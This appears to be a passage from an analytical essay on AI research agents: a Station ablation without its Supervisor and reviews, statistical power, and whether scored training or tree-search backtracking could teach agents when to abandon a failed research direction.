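Removing the Supervisor and the reviews lowered recovery on the first question from 75.8% to 57.9%. The average time an agent stayed with one direction fell from 67.0 to 55.5 ticks. The largest losses were in findings that build on earlier ones. The agents still found signs of planning inside the network, but they less often tested whether changing those internal signals also changed the network's plans.

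This is the best evidence so far that agents benefit from keeping a direction after failed experiments, and the power calculation suggests why. One small test has a 16% chance of detecting a real effect of 0.3 standard deviations, while four separate tests have about a 50% chance of detecting it at least once ($1-0.84^4\approx 0.50$). An agent that has to keep its direction after the first failure can run more of these tests.

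The comparison doesn't isolate persistence, though, because Du and Chung removed the Supervisor and the reviews together, and the reviews can improve a project without prolonging it. One agent had been studying how the network represents walls that never move. After reading in a review that this had little to do with planning, the agent applied the same analysis to the movable boxes. Without either mechanism, Station still recovered far more than the other two systems, so most of its lead on this question has some other cause.

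The choice of questions also favors persistence. Each one came from a paper that a leading conference had selected for an oral presentation, so there was certainly something to find. In ordinary research, many directions yield nothing, and an agent that must stay on one of those for 60 ticks will waste most of that time. Some of Station's agents probably wasted time this way. Du and Chung asked an author of the planning paper to rate 24 of the agents' proposals that didn't overlap with the paper's findings, and the author gave 75% of them 1 or 2 out of 5. The Supervisor generally approves a first proposal and then enforces it, so the rule keeps agents on poor directions as well as good ones.

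Station had recovered 61.2% of the findings by tick 100 and only 62.7% by tick 300. The extra work may have led to discoveries outside the three papers, which this measure doesn't count, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents mainly need to persist longer. A minimum commitment can keep an agent from quitting after one bad experiment, but it doesn't help the agent recognize when the direction has failed.

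### What scored training could teach

Training on a score can teach an agent to drop an approach that scores poorly, but in the two projects that Kirgis and colleagues studied, the agents had no number that could tell them an approach had failed. They had small experiments whose results could be interpreted in several ways and reviews that mixed fatal objections with minor ones.

Training on scored tasks might encourage agents to quit such projects too early. If a task gives a precise score after every experiment, one failure is good evidence against an idea, and an agent that then moves on will do well. Moving on after one failure is a mistake when the experiment has a power of 16%, because it would usually miss a real effect. This could explain why the agents trusted tiny tests, but nobody outside the companies knows how the models were trained, and the study didn't test this explanation.

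Developers could make scored tasks more realistic in this respect by showing the agent only noisy results from small samples during the work and computing its reward from a large hidden test at the end. An agent that dropped good ideas after one bad result would score lower than one that repeated the experiment first. This would give direct practice in weighing evidence, and the tasks would still take few resources to score. The tasks would not teach the agent to estimate how much a different research question is worth, which the stopping rule also requires.

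For open-ended projects, a developer can copy an agent when it must decide whether to abandon a direction, which isn't possible with people. One copy continues with the old direction and the other starts a new one. Comparing their results gives evidence about quitting too early, which ordinary project records lack. Somebody still has to grade the results. AI reviewers are a possible source of reward, but the ones Kirgis and colleagues used were given only bad papers, so they may simply reject everything.

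Comparing a single pair of copies also gives little evidence about which choice is better. If the better choice improves the final grade by 0.3 standard deviations, the developer would need about 175 copies for each choice to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $3,000 per run, that would cost about $1 million for one decision. Training can use much weaker evidence about each decision because errors average out over many decisions, but the total cost would still be large for projects that take six days.

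### Software that backtracks for the model

Some agent programs determine when to abandon an approach, so the model doesn't have to judge whether its current one was a mistake. A tree search, for example, keeps many versions of a project, selects which one the model should work on next, and can return to an earlier version when a branch fails.

Running such a program doesn't change the model's weights, so the model learns nothing lasting from it. Using the runs for reinforcement learning wouldn't necessarily help either, because the model gets no credit for selecting a branch when the software does it, just as it gets none for selecting a task it was assigned. The model would get better at improving whichever version it receives, but it might lose some of its ability to recognize a dead end because it would never need to use that ability.

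The developer could instead rewrite the search as a single record in which the model itself identifies the failure, gives a reason and goes back. A model trained to imitate that record is also trained on the decision to go back. But the training would be only as good as the search program's choices. In a scored task, the program can use the score to choose. In an open-ended project, it needs some other way to detect that a branch has failed, which is the judgment the model was supposed to learn.

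The results from Station suggest that the ability to go back isn't enough. AI Scientist-v2 can go back because it uses a tree search, but it recovered at most 19.2% of the findings about planning. Du and Chung concluded from its records and those of Codex Multiagent-v2 that both systems had chosen unsuitable things to look for inside the network early on, which held back the later work. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could also have started again, by using a sub-agent that had no information about the failed approach. They rarely did this, although they routinely used sub-agents for other jobs.
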